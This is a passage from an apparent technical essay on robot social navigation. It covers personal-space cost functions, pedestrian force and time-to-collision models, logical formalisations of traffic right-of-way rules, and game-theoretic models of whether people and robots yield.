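where d is the distance between centres, A is the cost at d = 0 and σ sets how fast the cost fades. With the invented values A = 10 points and σ = 0.6 m, a robot 0.9 m away costs 10 × exp(−0.81/0.72) = 3.2 points. At 0.6 m the cost is 6.1, and at 1.2 m it is 1.4.

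In the lift, the planner now sends the robot to a corner, where the penalty is lowest and where a person would probably stand. At the bus shelter, the penalty for passing is 3.2 points and the penalty for the delay from backing up is 12, as before, so the robot passes.

The bell shape has some experimental support. Karwowski and colleagues describe two studies, by Pacchierotti and colleagues and by Neggers and colleagues, in which people rated their comfort as a robot passed them at different distances. An upside-down Gaussian fitted the ratings in both studies, with only a small shift between the two curves.

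Planners often add up a cost over the whole trajectory, and here that has an unwelcome effect. For a robot that passes in a straight line, at relative speed v and with a closest distance of b, the total is

(Aσ√(2π) / v) exp(−b² / 2σ²).

With b = 0.9 m, the penalty is 4.9 points at 1 m/s and 2.4 points at 2 m/s, so the planner can halve it by passing twice as fast. In a later experiment, Neggers and colleagues had a robot pass and overtake people at several speeds, and found that higher speeds were less comfortable at small distances. An engineer can remove the incentive to speed up by penalizing only the closest moment, or by making σ larger when the robot goes faster.

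A round zone also treats a robot in front of someone the same as one behind them. The usual refinement gives the curve separate widths:

c(x, y) = A exp(−x² / 2σₓ² − y² / 2σᵧ²),

where x is how far the robot is in front of or behind the person, y is how far it is to the side, and σₓ is larger when the robot is in front. If σₓ is 1.2 m in front and the other widths stay at 0.6 m, a robot 1.2 m straight ahead of someone costs 6.1 points, while one at the same distance to the side or behind still costs 1.4.

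The evidence is mixed on whether personal space extends further in front, as it does in the formula. Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad (2025), in *Advancing a taxonomy for proxemics in robot social navigation*, review experiments in which people wanted more room in front and one in which they wanted more room behind. People may want more room in front because eye contact makes closeness feel more intimate, or more room behind because they can't watch what is there. In another experiment, people walking round an obstacle left less room on the side of their dominant hand, so the zone was lopsided. Nahum and colleagues conclude that it is largely unclear which shape fits best.

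No shape of personal space can make a robot wait its turn in a queue, because the robot has to respect the order in which people arrived and the cost depends only on their positions. Suppose the robot's proper place in a café is 0.7 m behind the last person, where the stretched cost is 5.1 points. At a free spot at the counter, 1.2 m to one side of the person being served, the cost is 1.4. The planner would therefore choose the counter and jump the queue.

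### People as sources of repulsion

Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár took a different route in 1995. In *Social Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics* they treated each walker as a particle that accelerates towards a goal and away from other people and walls:

dv/dt = (v⁰e − v) / T + Σ f(other people) + Σ f(walls).

The first term pulls the walker's velocity v towards a preferred speed v⁰ in the desired direction e, and T is the time this adjustment takes. The terms f push the walker away from each other person and each wall. The push from a person comes from a "potential", which works like a hill with that person near the top, and its direction is downhill. A common choice is

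V = V₀ exp(−b / B),

where B sets how quickly the hill flattens out. If b were plain distance the hill would be round. Helbing and Molnár instead gave it elliptical contours that point along the other person's direction of motion. The two foci of each ellipse are where that person is now and where they will be about one step later, and b is half the ellipse's shorter width. With a step of 0.6 m and B = 0.3 m, the potential 1 m ahead of a walker is about four times that at 1 m to the side, and about eight times that at 1 m behind. The stretch towards the front therefore comes from the walker's own movement, and it disappears when they stand still.

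*Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013) describes a later version that uses the relative velocity of the two people. Its push has a sideways part, so simulated walkers step aside as well as slow down. *Computer Simulations of Pedestrian Dynamics and Trail Formation* explains that all these forces represent the effect of information on a person's decisions and are not physical, so Newton's law that every action has an equal reaction does not hold. For example, someone may swerve around a man reading his phone while he does not react.

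A robot can use the model by calculating the forces on itself and moving as a walker would. The arithmetic is quick, and in a lift the pushes from passengers and walls roughly balance, so the robot settles into the largest space. The results are worse on a narrow pavement. Karwowski and colleagues warn that robots steered only by such forces may move back and forth without getting anywhere, and opposing pushes from the shelter, the kerb and an oncoming pushchair could cause this. Helbing and Molnár also set out to describe how crowds move, not to guide robots. Even if the model describes well how people move round each other, an engineer may not learn from it what they will accept from a machine.

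### Time to collision

Two people who walk side by side, 2 m apart and at the same speed, never meet. If they instead walk straight towards each other from 2 m apart at 1.3 m/s each, they meet after 2 / 2.6 = 0.77 seconds. A penalty that depends only on distance gives both scenes the same score, although only the second requires anyone to act to avoid a collision.

Ioannis Karamouzas and colleagues compared the two measures on recordings of real pedestrians in *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions* (2014). They counted how often pairs of walkers came into a given arrangement and compared this with how often it would occur if people ignored each other. An arrangement that is rarer than chance is one that people steer to avoid. When the researchers sorted the pairs by distance, the amount of avoidance still depended on how fast the two were approaching. When they sorted them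 by time to collision, the time until the two would bump into each other if neither changed course or speed, the approach speed made almost no further difference. The strength of avoidance followed the formula

E(t) = (k / t²) exp(−t / t₀),

where t is the time to collision and k is a constant. Beyond about t₀ people hardly react. For two people walking head-on at 1.3 m/s each, with t₀ = 2.4 seconds, the avoidance at a separation of 2 m is about 5.5 times as strong as at 4 m.

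The cut-off t₀ was 2.4 seconds in an outdoor dataset and 1.4 seconds at a bottleneck. It shrank in nearly the same proportion as the time a walker needed to cover the typical gap to a neighbour, so people in a dense crowd apparently attend only to the next second or so. A robot that used the outdoor value in a crowded doorway would react to possible collisions that the people around it were still ignoring.

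Time to collision also fails in some cases. Nobody is about to collide in a stationary lift or queue, so a robot could stand nose to nose with the only other passenger without penalty. Nor does the measure penalise a pass at the bus shelter on parallel lines, whether the gap is 0.1 m or 1 m. It is also sensitive to small errors when the gap is narrow. If the robot and the pushchair are 3 m apart, approach at a combined 2 m/s and will clear each other by 0.1 m, an error of 2 degrees in the estimated heading changes the forecast from "never" to 1.5 seconds.

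Planners therefore tend to combine the two measures. The planner in *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator set, among other things, how cautious the robot should be about personal space. This setting switches the radius of the zone around each person between about 0.5, 1.2 and 3.7 m, the outer limits of Hall's first three zones. A separate setting controls how readily the robot yields, and its cost function uses the power law for time to collision. To choose how many seconds ahead the robot should look, Schaible and colleagues divide a distance by a typical walking speed of 1.34 m/s, so 1.2 m becomes 0.9 seconds and 3.7 m becomes 2.8 seconds.

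Schaible and colleagues' planner treats clearance from people as a soft constraint during the calculation, then checks the result and commands a controlled stop if the clearance is too small. The robot can therefore still respond when a rigid radius would leave the planner without a solution. They present Hall's distances as better grounded than arbitrary tuning, which is true only up to a point. The numbers come from interviews with mid-century American professionals, and someone still has to choose the setting for each site.

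### Groups and activities

A penalty around each person has the same flaw as the distance metrics when a parent and child walk 2 m apart. With the round Gaussian, driving between them, 1.2 m from the centre of each, gives a total penalty of 2.7 points. Going round the outside, 0.95 m from the parent's centre, gives 2.9, so the planner selects the route that splits them up.

The remedy is to attach a cost to the space between people who are together:

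c_group = G exp(−ℓ² / 2σ²),

where ℓ is the distance from the robot to the straight line joining them. With G = 10 and σ = 0.6 m, driving between the parent and child costs 12.7 points in all, while going round costs 5.7.

Hall noted that Americans recognise an invisible boundary around two or three people in conversation. Researchers now call the shared space inside such a group its "O-space". Several studies that Karwowski and colleagues review found that people leave more room around a group than the sum of its members' personal spaces, which supports giving the group its own term. The usual guideline is to go round the group, or to pass through it politely where a corridor is too narrow.

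The same formula can keep a robot from interrupting an activity. Suppose a visitor to a gallery stands 3 m from a painting, and a robot can pass 1.5 m in front of her or 0.9 m behind. With the round Gaussian, the route in front has a penalty of 0.4 points and the route behind has 3.2, so the robot blocks her view. Stretching the zone towards the front raises the penalty for the front route to 4.6, but the robot can then pass 2.5 m in front of her, close to the wall, for a penalty of only 1.1. If ℓ is measured from the line between the visitor and the painting, any route across that line has a penalty of at least 10 points and the route behind her has 6.5, so the robot passes behind. A line from a photographer to the people posing, or from a traveller to a suitcase, would work in the same way.

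With these terms, the difficulty is in recognizing the situation rather than calculating the geometry. The robot has to know that the two walkers are a parent and child, and that the visitor is still looking at the painting, because the line between them no longer matters once she turns to her phone. Some planners use a vision-language model to make these judgments. What people are doing also changes how much room they want from each other. Schmitz, Reader and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller preferred interpersonal distance for joint versus parallel action*, found that people prefer to be closer when coordinating towards a shared goal than when acting separately side by side.

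A queue needs a line between each person and the next, and another from the first person to the counter. These lines would have discouraged the airport cleaning robot from pushing into the café queue. A robot that needed to reach the far side would wait or detour until the delay outweighed the penalty for crossing. But a robot sent to buy coffee could still take the free spot beside the counter without queuing, since no line runs through it.

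### How close may a robot come?

Everything so far assumes that people want the same room from a robot as from a person. The experiments that Karwowski and colleagues review give no single figure for robots. In one, participants rated 1.2 to 2.4 m as the most comfortable range for interacting with a robot. In another, between 73 and 85% of participants were comfortable within Hall's personal zone, at 0.46 to 1.22 m. In a third, the comfort zone ended at 1.73 m for someone standing and 1.82 m for someone sitting. When a robot was handing something over, seated people preferred it to stop at about 0.5 m because they didn't have to stretch or get up.

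The handover result suggests that much of the disagreement comes from differences in the robot's task. Speed also contributes. Butler and Agah found that people were most comfortable with a robot moving round them at 0.25 to 0.4 m/s and uncomfortable above 1 m/s. Sardar and colleagues found that a robot approaching at 1 m/s earned more trust than one approaching at 0.4 m/s, while human approachers earned more trust at the slower speed. These two results may be compatible, since trust and comfort are different measures.

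Findings on the direction of approach are also mixed. In most experiments, people disliked a robot coming from behind, but results for frontal approaches differ. Seated participants in a study by Walters and colleagues found a direct frontal approach uncomfortable and preferred one from the side, while those in a study by Torta and colleagues were comfortable with approaches within 35 degrees of straight ahead and uncomfortable at 70 degrees. Familiarity also matters, since people who had owned pets or worked with robots needed less room in a study by Takayama and Pantofaru.

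At the same centre-to-centre distance, a wider robot's side is closer to a person. If the centres are 1.2 m apart, the near side of a robot 0.6 m wide is 0.9 m from the person's centre, and that of a robot 1.2 m wide is 0.6 m away. It is harder to say how much a large or tall machine adds to people's unease beyond this effect. Nahum and colleagues relay a complaint, made in an earlier survey, that reviewers of the field have neglected differences between types of robot.

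The design of the experiments makes it hard to separate these influences. Nahum and colleagues found 34 experimental papers on robots and personal space from 2020 to 2024. In 23 of them, the researchers varied only one attribute, such as speed, so they could not tell whether its effect depended on anything else. Twenty-five of the 34 were laboratory studies, and only one took place outdoors in a real setting. A designer who needs a distance for a tall robot overtaking strangers from behind on a wet pavement will have to guess or run a trial.

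One result casts some doubt on whether distance is the right thing to measure. In a hallway study by Pacchierotti and colleagues, the size of the gap made no significant difference to people's discomfort when the robot signalled early which way it would pass. The study used a single hallway, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap had no effect. Still, the result fits the experiment in the mock apartment corridor, where people preferred the robot that moved aside early.

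## Can right-of-way be written as a logical rule?

A penalty on distance could not make a robot wait its turn in the café queue, because a turn depends on the order of events. Logic can express that order, and road traffic is the best place to try it because governments have already written down who gives way to whom.

### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. The simplest version used for traffic, linear temporal logic, treats time as a sequence of moments. It keeps the usual symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and adds four operators:

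- □p: p holds now and at every later moment;
- ◇p: p holds now or at some later moment;
- ○p: p holds at the next moment;
- p U q: q holds sooner or later, and p holds at every moment until then.

Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code requires a driver at a stop sign to stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap. In linear temporal logic, the core of this rule is "stop U gap", where U means "until". This logic cannot express how long something lasts, so many engineers prefer metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to the operators. For example, ◇[0,1] p means that p holds at some moment within the next second.

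A planner can use such a formula as a hard constraint and discard every trajectory that would break it. A program called a monitor can also check recorded traffic against the formula and flag each vehicle that broke it.

### Rule 170 and the person at the kerb

Rule 170 covers junctions. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, give its central duty in a formula that Alves had developed earlier with other colleagues:

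□(watch(AV, JC, RU) ∧ cross(RU, JC) → give-way(AV, JC)).

AV is the autonomous vehicle, JC the junction and RU a road user. The formula means that, at every moment, if the vehicle is watching for road users and one of them is crossing the junction, the vehicle gives way.

Under the usual order of operations, watching is part of the formula's "if" condition. A vehicle that never looks makes that condition false, so it satisfies the formula even while driving at someone. The plain-English description beside the formula makes watching a duty, which requires different brackets: □(watch ∧ (cross → give-way)). A monitor would run either version without raising an error.

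The Highway Code changed its rule for turning drivers in January 2022. Under the older wording, preserved in *Using the road*, drivers had to watch out for pedestrians crossing the road they were turning into, and give way to those who had started to cross. Under the current *Using the road (159 to 203)*, drivers should "give way to pedestrians crossing or waiting to cross", and this applies to the road they are leaving as well as the one they are entering. However, the word "priority" still applies only to people who have started to cross.

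The rules also differ in legal force. At a zebra crossing, drivers "should" give way to people who are waiting and "MUST" give way to anyone who has moved onto the crossing. "MUST" marks a legal requirement. A court can still use a breach of the other rules as evidence of liability, according to *Changes to The Highway Code* (2022), a government blog post. The arrow in the formula cannot express this difference. One reader of the post asked whether the new rule applied only at T-junctions or also at the exit of a fast roundabout. An engineer would have to settle that before defining JC.

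The 2022 revision is easy to write into the rule by replacing "cross" with "cross ∨ waiting", but waiting is hard to sense. A car can check whether someone is on the carriageway, whereas waiting to cross depends on the person's intention. Suppose three people stand half a metre from the kerb at a corner. One is waiting to cross, one is waiting for a friend, and one is finishing a text message before crossing. A laser scanner would record much the same position and speed for all three. A car that gives way to everyone near a kerb could stay stopped until the friend arrives, while one that waits for someone to step onto the road is following the pre-2022 rule. Cameras can detect a turned head or a step forward, but these cues only improve the guess about intention.

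Schwammberger and Alves could not represent someone who is about to cross, because their model of the road has lanes and crossings but no pavement. They instead treat such a person as a static object that is either present or absent, much like a crosswalk that appears whenever a pedestrian wants to cross. This is a fair simplification for studying the logic, but it assumes the car already knows whether someone wants to cross, which a real car has to find out.

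Their main addition is a way to express space. The formula re(E) ⌢ free means that there is free space directly in front of the space car E occupies. In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata* (2022), Alves and Schwammberger combine this with timing. They draw rule 170 as a state diagram in which the car moves from "at the junction" to "on the junction" only if there is no potential collision, no pedestrian ahead and a safe gap. Making this check takes a little time. They used the older wording about pedestrians, so anyone building a car from the diagram would have to revise that part.

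### Grading how far a rule is met

A yes-or-no formula treats a driver who rolls over a stop line at walking pace the same as one who ignores the sign at 50 km/h. Signal temporal logic can tell them apart, because it works on measured quantities and gives each formula a score, called its robustness. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, counts this as an advantage of temporal logics. The score follows simple rules:

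- for "x ≥ c", it is x − c;
- for "p and q", it is the smaller of the two scores, and for "p or q" the larger;
- for "not p", it is the score of p with its sign reversed;
- for "always p", it is the lowest score p has at any moment, and for "eventually p" the highest.

The score is positive if the vehicle kept the rule and negative if it broke it, and its size gives the margin. For example, the Highway Code advises drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 m when overtaking at up to 30 mph. A car whose smallest gap is 1.8 m scores 0.3, and one whose smallest gap is 1.2 m scores −0.3. A planner can then choose the trajectory with the higher score, which makes the rule something like an objective to maximize.

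When a rule combines different quantities, its score can depend on the units. Under the Highway Code, drivers should pass a horse at under 10 mph and leave at least 2 m of space. A car that passes at 9.8 mph with 2.5 m of space scores 0.2 for speed and 0.5 for distance, and its overall score is the lower of the two, 0.2. If the engineer measures speed in km/h instead, the same manoeuvre scores 0.32 overall. Engineers can rescale the quantities to avoid this, but then they have to decide how many miles per hour should count the same as a metre, which the Code doesn't specify.

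"Crossing" is either true or false, so an engineer would also have to replace it with a measured quantity before grading right-of-way. One such quantity is the number of seconds between the car leaving a spot and the pedestrian reaching it.

### German rules and recorded drivers

The most thorough attempt on right-of-way discussed here comes from Munich. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), translated German junction rules with the help of court decisions, legal commentaries and lawyers. They gave each road sign a number for each direction of travel. A driver going straight on has priority 5 on a priority road, 3 where there is no sign, 2 at a give-way sign and 1 at a stop sign, and the higher number goes first. If the numbers are equal, the vehicle coming from the right goes first. Their priority rule has this form:

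□(the other vehicle has priority → □(do not endanger it) ∨ stay off the junction).

Assigning the numbers was the easy part, because German law already ranks the signs. "Endanger" was harder. In their definition, a car that crosses another's path endangers it in any of these cases:

- the other car reaches the shared area within 1.0 second while the first is still there;
- the first car enters the area within 0.5 seconds while the other is still there;
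- the other car is within 15 m and slowing by 1 m/s² or more.

Suppose a car pulls out and blocks the road 35 m ahead of a driver doing 50 km/h. The driver immediately brakes hard, at 6 m/s², and stops about 19 m short of the car. Most people would say the car had endangered the driver. The definition doesn't count this as endangerment, because the driver never braked within 15 m of the car, but it does count a case where a driver slows gently at 14 m.

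The researchers then ran their formulas on vehicles recorded at two German junctions with priority signs. Almost all the vehicles satisfied the priority rule and the rule about giving way when turning left. About 90% satisfied the stop-sign rule. Most of the failures came from drivers who rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line.

The 90% figure overstates drivers' compliance, because most of the recorded vehicles never passed the stop sign and so satisfied the rule automatically. If 10% of all vehicles broke the rule and fewer than half encountered the sign, then more than a fifth of those that encountered it broke the rule. However, the formula is strict. It requires the car to stand still for 3 seconds within 1 m of the line, so a cautious driver who stops 1.5 m short and then drives on also fails.

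The same doubt applies to "almost all" for the priority rule, because a driver who meets nobody at a junction cannot break it. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, show how much counting such cases can matter. They checked recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China against a rule that a driver changing lanes must leave a safe distance to the vehicle behind. Violations were negligible when measured over the whole recording, but about one in four lane changes broke the rule.

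Human drivers do much worse on motorways. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues tested more than 2,500 recorded vehicles. Of these, 62.92% kept a safe distance, 77.92% kept to the speed limit and only 36.56% obeyed every rule tested. Either the formulas are stricter than the law or many drivers break the law, and we can't tell which from the recordings. Either way, a self-driving car that satisfies all the formulas will drive differently from most drivers around it. The researchers argue that this need not disrupt traffic, because a machine reacts faster and can follow more closely without breaking the distance rule.

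### Right-of-way is given, not taken

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules written for machines from the start. Their *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* calls the approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It specifies how a car must behave so that it is never to blame for a crash. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

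d = v_r T + ½aT² + (v_r + aT)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and T is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car accelerates at a until it responds, and then brakes at only b_min.

For two cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with the illustrative values T = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43 m. If the rear car is assumed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to 24 m. The motorway formula by Maierhofer and colleagues has a similar structure, but they assumed a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at about 10 m/s² for both cars. At the same speeds, their formula requires 7 m, so the safe distance depends strongly on the assumptions about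 braking and reactions.

One of the RSS principles is that right-of-way is given, not taken. A car with priority may expect others to yield, but when another car plainly won't, the car with priority must brake if it can. For example, a green light does not entitle it to hit someone who has run a red. German courts apply a similar idea where a lane ends and drivers should take turns merging. According to Esterle and colleagues, a merging driver may not force their way in if others refuse to let them, and if they crash, courts often split the blame.

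The principle prevents crashes caused by drivers insisting on their rights, but it gives a car little guidance on when to go. A car that treats every hesitation as a refusal would keep giving way indefinitely. Esterle and colleagues also point out that RSS can check its rules only between the car and one other road user at a time, but zip merging involves at least three vehicles. Maierhofer and colleagues note in their study of junctions that RSS has no basis in any country's law, so a car could satisfy it and still break a local traffic rule.

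### Judgement inside the predicates

The parts of a formula that come out true or false, such as "crossing" or "endangers", are called predicates. The logic combines them faultlessly, but somebody has to define them, and that is where most of the legal judgement goes. These are some of the choices researchers made:

| Wording or idea in the rules | What replaced it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 8 or more vehicles within 20 m | Esterle and colleagues |
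| "Substantially higher" speed when overtaking | at least 10 km/h faster | Esterle and colleagues |
| Going so slowly as to impede traffic | 54 km/h or more below the permitted or suggested speed | Maierhofer and colleagues (motorways) |
| Safe gap at a junction | free space at least as long as a value left open | Alves and Schwammberger |

Only the 10 km/h figure comes from a court ruling, and that ruling was about trucks. Esterle and colleagues applied it to cars because they had no better figure. Alves and Schwammberger explain that the right length for the safe gap depends on the road surface, the weather, the brakes and other factors.

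Suppose an engineer writes □(enter → safe-to-proceed) and proves that the car always satisfies it. The proof shows only that the car never enters a junction unless its own test for "safe to proceed" is met. If that test ignores ice, the proof is still valid, but the car could enter when it is unsafe. "Unreasonably interfere" would be harder to formalize, because the engineer needs to measure interference and decide which reasons justify it. Holding someone up for four seconds may be reasonable for an ambulance but unreasonable for a car whose passenger is sightseeing.

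In the motorway study, Maierhofer and colleagues argue that much of this vagueness exists because courts must be able to decide cases without good evidence. A self-driving car, they say, records everything around it and so can apply a precise rule. This seems right for following distances but is less convincing for "without good reason", since a better recording of a slow driver would not show whether the reason was good. A later section discusses whether such terms could ever be defined completely, which is the problem of open texture.

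### Rules with exceptions

Traffic law also has many exceptions, and ordinary logic handles them clumsily. German drivers may not pass other vehicles on the right. Esterle and colleagues found exceptions for lanes that branch off, acceleration lanes, dense traffic and built-up areas, and the last of these has its own exception for motorways. They add the opposite of each exception to the rule's "if" part, so the ban applies only if the car is not in a lane that branches off, not in an acceleration lane, and so on. If a legislature adds another exception, somebody has to rewrite the formula and check it again.

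Defeasible deontic logic deals with this more naturally. "Deontic" means that it has symbols for what is obligatory (O), permitted (P) and forbidden (F), which linear temporal logic lacks. "Defeasible" means that a rule holds unless an exception applies, and the exceptions need not all be listed in the rule. Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and colleagues used this logic to encode overtaking rules from Queensland. Australians drive on the left, and their road rules forbid overtaking to the left of a vehicle, except in certain cases. One is on a multi-lane road where the driver can safely pass in a marked lane on that side. A simplified encoding is:

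- r₁: there is a vehicle ahead ⇒ F(overtake on the left)
- r₂: the road is multi-lane, and a marked lane on the left is safe ⇒ P(overtake on the left)
- r₂ > r₁

The double arrow means "normally", and the last line gives r₂ precedence when both rules apply. On a single-lane road, only r₁ applies, so the car may not pass. On a multi-lane road with a safe lane, r₂ overrides r₁ and the car may pass. Another exception, such as one for a vehicle that is signalling and turning right, can be added as r₃ with its own line of precedence, without changing r₁.

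The logic doesn't define the word "safe", which still appears in r₂. It also can't supply an order of precedence that the law leaves out. In Germany, traffic on the main carriageway has right-of-way, but drivers must also let others merge alternately where a lane ends. Esterle and colleagues complain that the regulations don't state which rule is the exception. Without a line stating which rule takes precedence, the logic yields no conclusion about who goes first.

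### Translating the law automatically

All of these translations took experts a lot of work, and each country has its own code, so researchers have tried using language models instead. TR2MTL, a system by Manas and colleagues, translates German and international traffic rules into metric temporal logic. According to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review of the field, it translated 72.91% of rules correctly when it used GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would translate a set of ten rules without any mistakes about 4% of the time.

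GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well do better. But *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, published in September 2026, still treats the problem as open. It reports that language models often produce logic that has syntax errors or leaves out part of the meaning, unless people first simplify or restructure the text. It proposes a prompt that leads the model through four stages to produce Prolog, a programming language built on logical rules.

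Syntax errors are less worrying because the program fails to run and somebody notices. A misplaced bracket like the one in rule 170 produces a formula that runs without error but permits a car not to look. To catch this, a person has to read the formula carefully or test it on cases where the right answer is known, so automatic translation shifts much of the experts' work to checking.

### Ships and good seamanship

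The international rules for preventing collisions at sea handle the same problem differently. Some of them are easy to write as logic. When two power-driven vessels are crossing and risk collision, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way. A computer can work out which vessel that is from a bearing. The other vessel must keep its course and speed at first, so priority at sea comes with a duty to be predictable. That vessel may act once the first is clearly not keeping out of the way, and it must act once the first can no longer prevent a collision by its own action alone.

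But the rules state that following them is not enough. Rule 2 holds crews responsible for neglecting any precaution required "by the ordinary practice of seamen" or by special circumstances. It also allows a vessel to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Rule 8 calls for action in ample time and with due regard to good seamanship.

An engineer could therefore prove that an autonomous ship obeys every rule about bearings and still not know whether it complies with the whole code. Road codes also rely on judgement, through words like "safe" and "sufficient", but an engineer can replace those words with numbers and forget that they called for judgement. The wording of Rule 2 makes such a substitution harder to miss, and it sets the judgement of competent seafarers as the standard.

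### The pavement

Pavements have no code like these for engineers to translate. The Highway Code's chapter for walkers, *Rules for pedestrians (1 to 35)*, covers how to cross a road and what to expect from turning traffic, but it has no rule for which of two people goes first past a bus shelter. Some places have statutes about delivery robots, discussed in a later section, but these govern the robot and do not describe how walkers treat each other.

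An engineer can still write a formula for the shelter, such as

□(in-strip(pushchair) ∧ ¬in-strip(robot) → wait(robot)).

If the pushchair is already in the narrow strip and the robot isn't, the robot waits. This rule is at least plausible, and the robot can probably sense both conditions. But the formula doesn't cover the case where the two arrive together. Maierhofer and colleagues note a similar gap in some countries' road rules, which leave priority undetermined when everyone reaches an uncontrolled junction at once. On the road, though, an authority can put up a sign, and a court can decide afterwards who should have waited.

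The Munich researchers could look up how German judges had interpreted "endanger" and ask lawyers to check their understanding. But anyone would have to ask people or watch what they do to learn whether a parent with a pushchair goes before a robot, or whether standing beside the shelter counts as waiting to come through.

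## Why does yielding depend on what each side expects of the other?

A rule that lets whoever is already beside the bus shelter go first doesn't help when the robot and the pushchair arrive together. Going first saves time only if the other side waits, so each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Pedestrians and drivers routinely rely on such expectations. On the via del Babuino in Rome, residents cross calmly through the traffic, while tourists hesitate and then dash. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* attributes the difference to the residents' sense of how local drivers behave.

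### The bus shelter as a game of chicken

Game theorists call this situation "chicken", after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Here are some invented costs for the shelter, with the robot's cost first in each pair:

| | Parent goes | Parent waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes** | 100, 100 | 0, 1 |
| **Robot waits** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both wait, each loses 2, because they have wasted time and still have to sort out who goes. If one goes and the other waits, the outcome is stable, since neither could do better by changing only its own choice. But each side prefers to be the one that goes, which makes this harder to settle than whether to keep left or right.

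There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. Let q be the probability that the robot goes. The parent's expected cost is 100q for going and q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q for waiting. These are equal when

100q = 2 − q, so q = 2/101,

or about 2%. If q is higher than that, the parent should wait, and if it is lower, the parent should go. The costs are symmetrical, so in equilibrium the parent also goes with probability 2/101.

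If strangers behaved like this, both would wait in 96% of meetings, and each would lose 1.98 points on average. Under a fixed rule about who goes first, the side that always waits loses only 1 point, so even that side is better off with the rule.

Suppose people know that the robot always waits. Then q = 0, and the parent's cost is 0 for going and 2 for waiting, so the parent always goes. For a single meeting, this outcome has the lowest total cost in the table. On a busy pavement, though, the next person arrives before the robot has moved, so it has to wait again.

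### Will people take advantage of machines that always yield?

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to predict that people will be able to step in front of self-driving cars "with impunity" because the cars avoid risk. According to his university, UC Santa Cruz, he thought this might slow the cars enough to put buyers off, but might also encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking. In a blog post, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050. Pedestrians could also step in front of a car that follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, since it brakes even for people who go when they don't have priority.

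The prediction assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that Millard-Ball himself pointed this out. Suppose human drivers fail to stop for 5% of the people who step out and automated cars always stop. If half the cars are automated and all look alike, the chance that the next one won't stop is 2.5%, and pedestrians with the payoffs above should wait. Once about 60% are automated, the chance falls below 2/101 and they should all step out. Behaviour could therefore change quite suddenly.

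It could also take a long time to arrive, because being hit by a car is far worse than a hundred short waits. If a collision means losing C points, the same calculation gives q = 2/(C + 1). With C at a million, a pedestrian should step out only if the chance that the car keeps going is below about 1 in 500,000, which requires a lot of confidence in the car's sensors. A delivery robot at walking pace can do much less harm, so people have less reason not to step in front of one.

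Charles Fox and Fanta Camara, who study how pedestrians and vehicles negotiate, take the problem seriously enough to want vehicles that sometimes don't yield. With colleagues they developed a model called Sequential Chicken, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same point along two rows of boxes. On each turn both choose at once between moving one box (slow) and two boxes (fast). If the vehicle is y boxes away and the pedestrian x, the value of the position is

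v(y, x) = the equilibrium value of the game with outcomes v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2), v(y−2, x−1) and v(y−2, x−2).

The calculation starts at the collision point and works backwards. It measures everything in seconds, so a crash penalty of 100 means that a player would give up 100 seconds to avoid a crash. As the two players get closer, each one's probability of slowing down on a given turn rises towards one half. One of them has nearly always yielded before they meet, but the small remaining chance that neither will gives each a reason to yield.

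The review *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) summarises early tests that fitted the model to people playing the game in a laboratory. Soni and Fox then tested the model with a real vehicle big enough to carry a passenger, in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026). Each of 27 people crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the pedestrians had to put a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by a similar proportion. The passenger could cut the power at any moment.

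The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour well at distances between 4 m and 1 m, but in the best fit a crash was only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were protecting their personal space as well as avoiding a collision, or that they trusted the passenger to stop in time. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also had no comparison with a vehicle that always yielded, so it doesn't show that occasionally refusing to yield gets a vehicle through faster. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts, but this figure means little because the experimenter kept adjusting the vehicle's starting position to make the contests close.

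The clearest sign of exploitation came from emergency stops in only three of 540 crossings. The pedestrians involved said they had deliberately tested the passenger's reactions, and would have been less aggressive without a passenger there to stop the vehicle.

### A robot that ignored people

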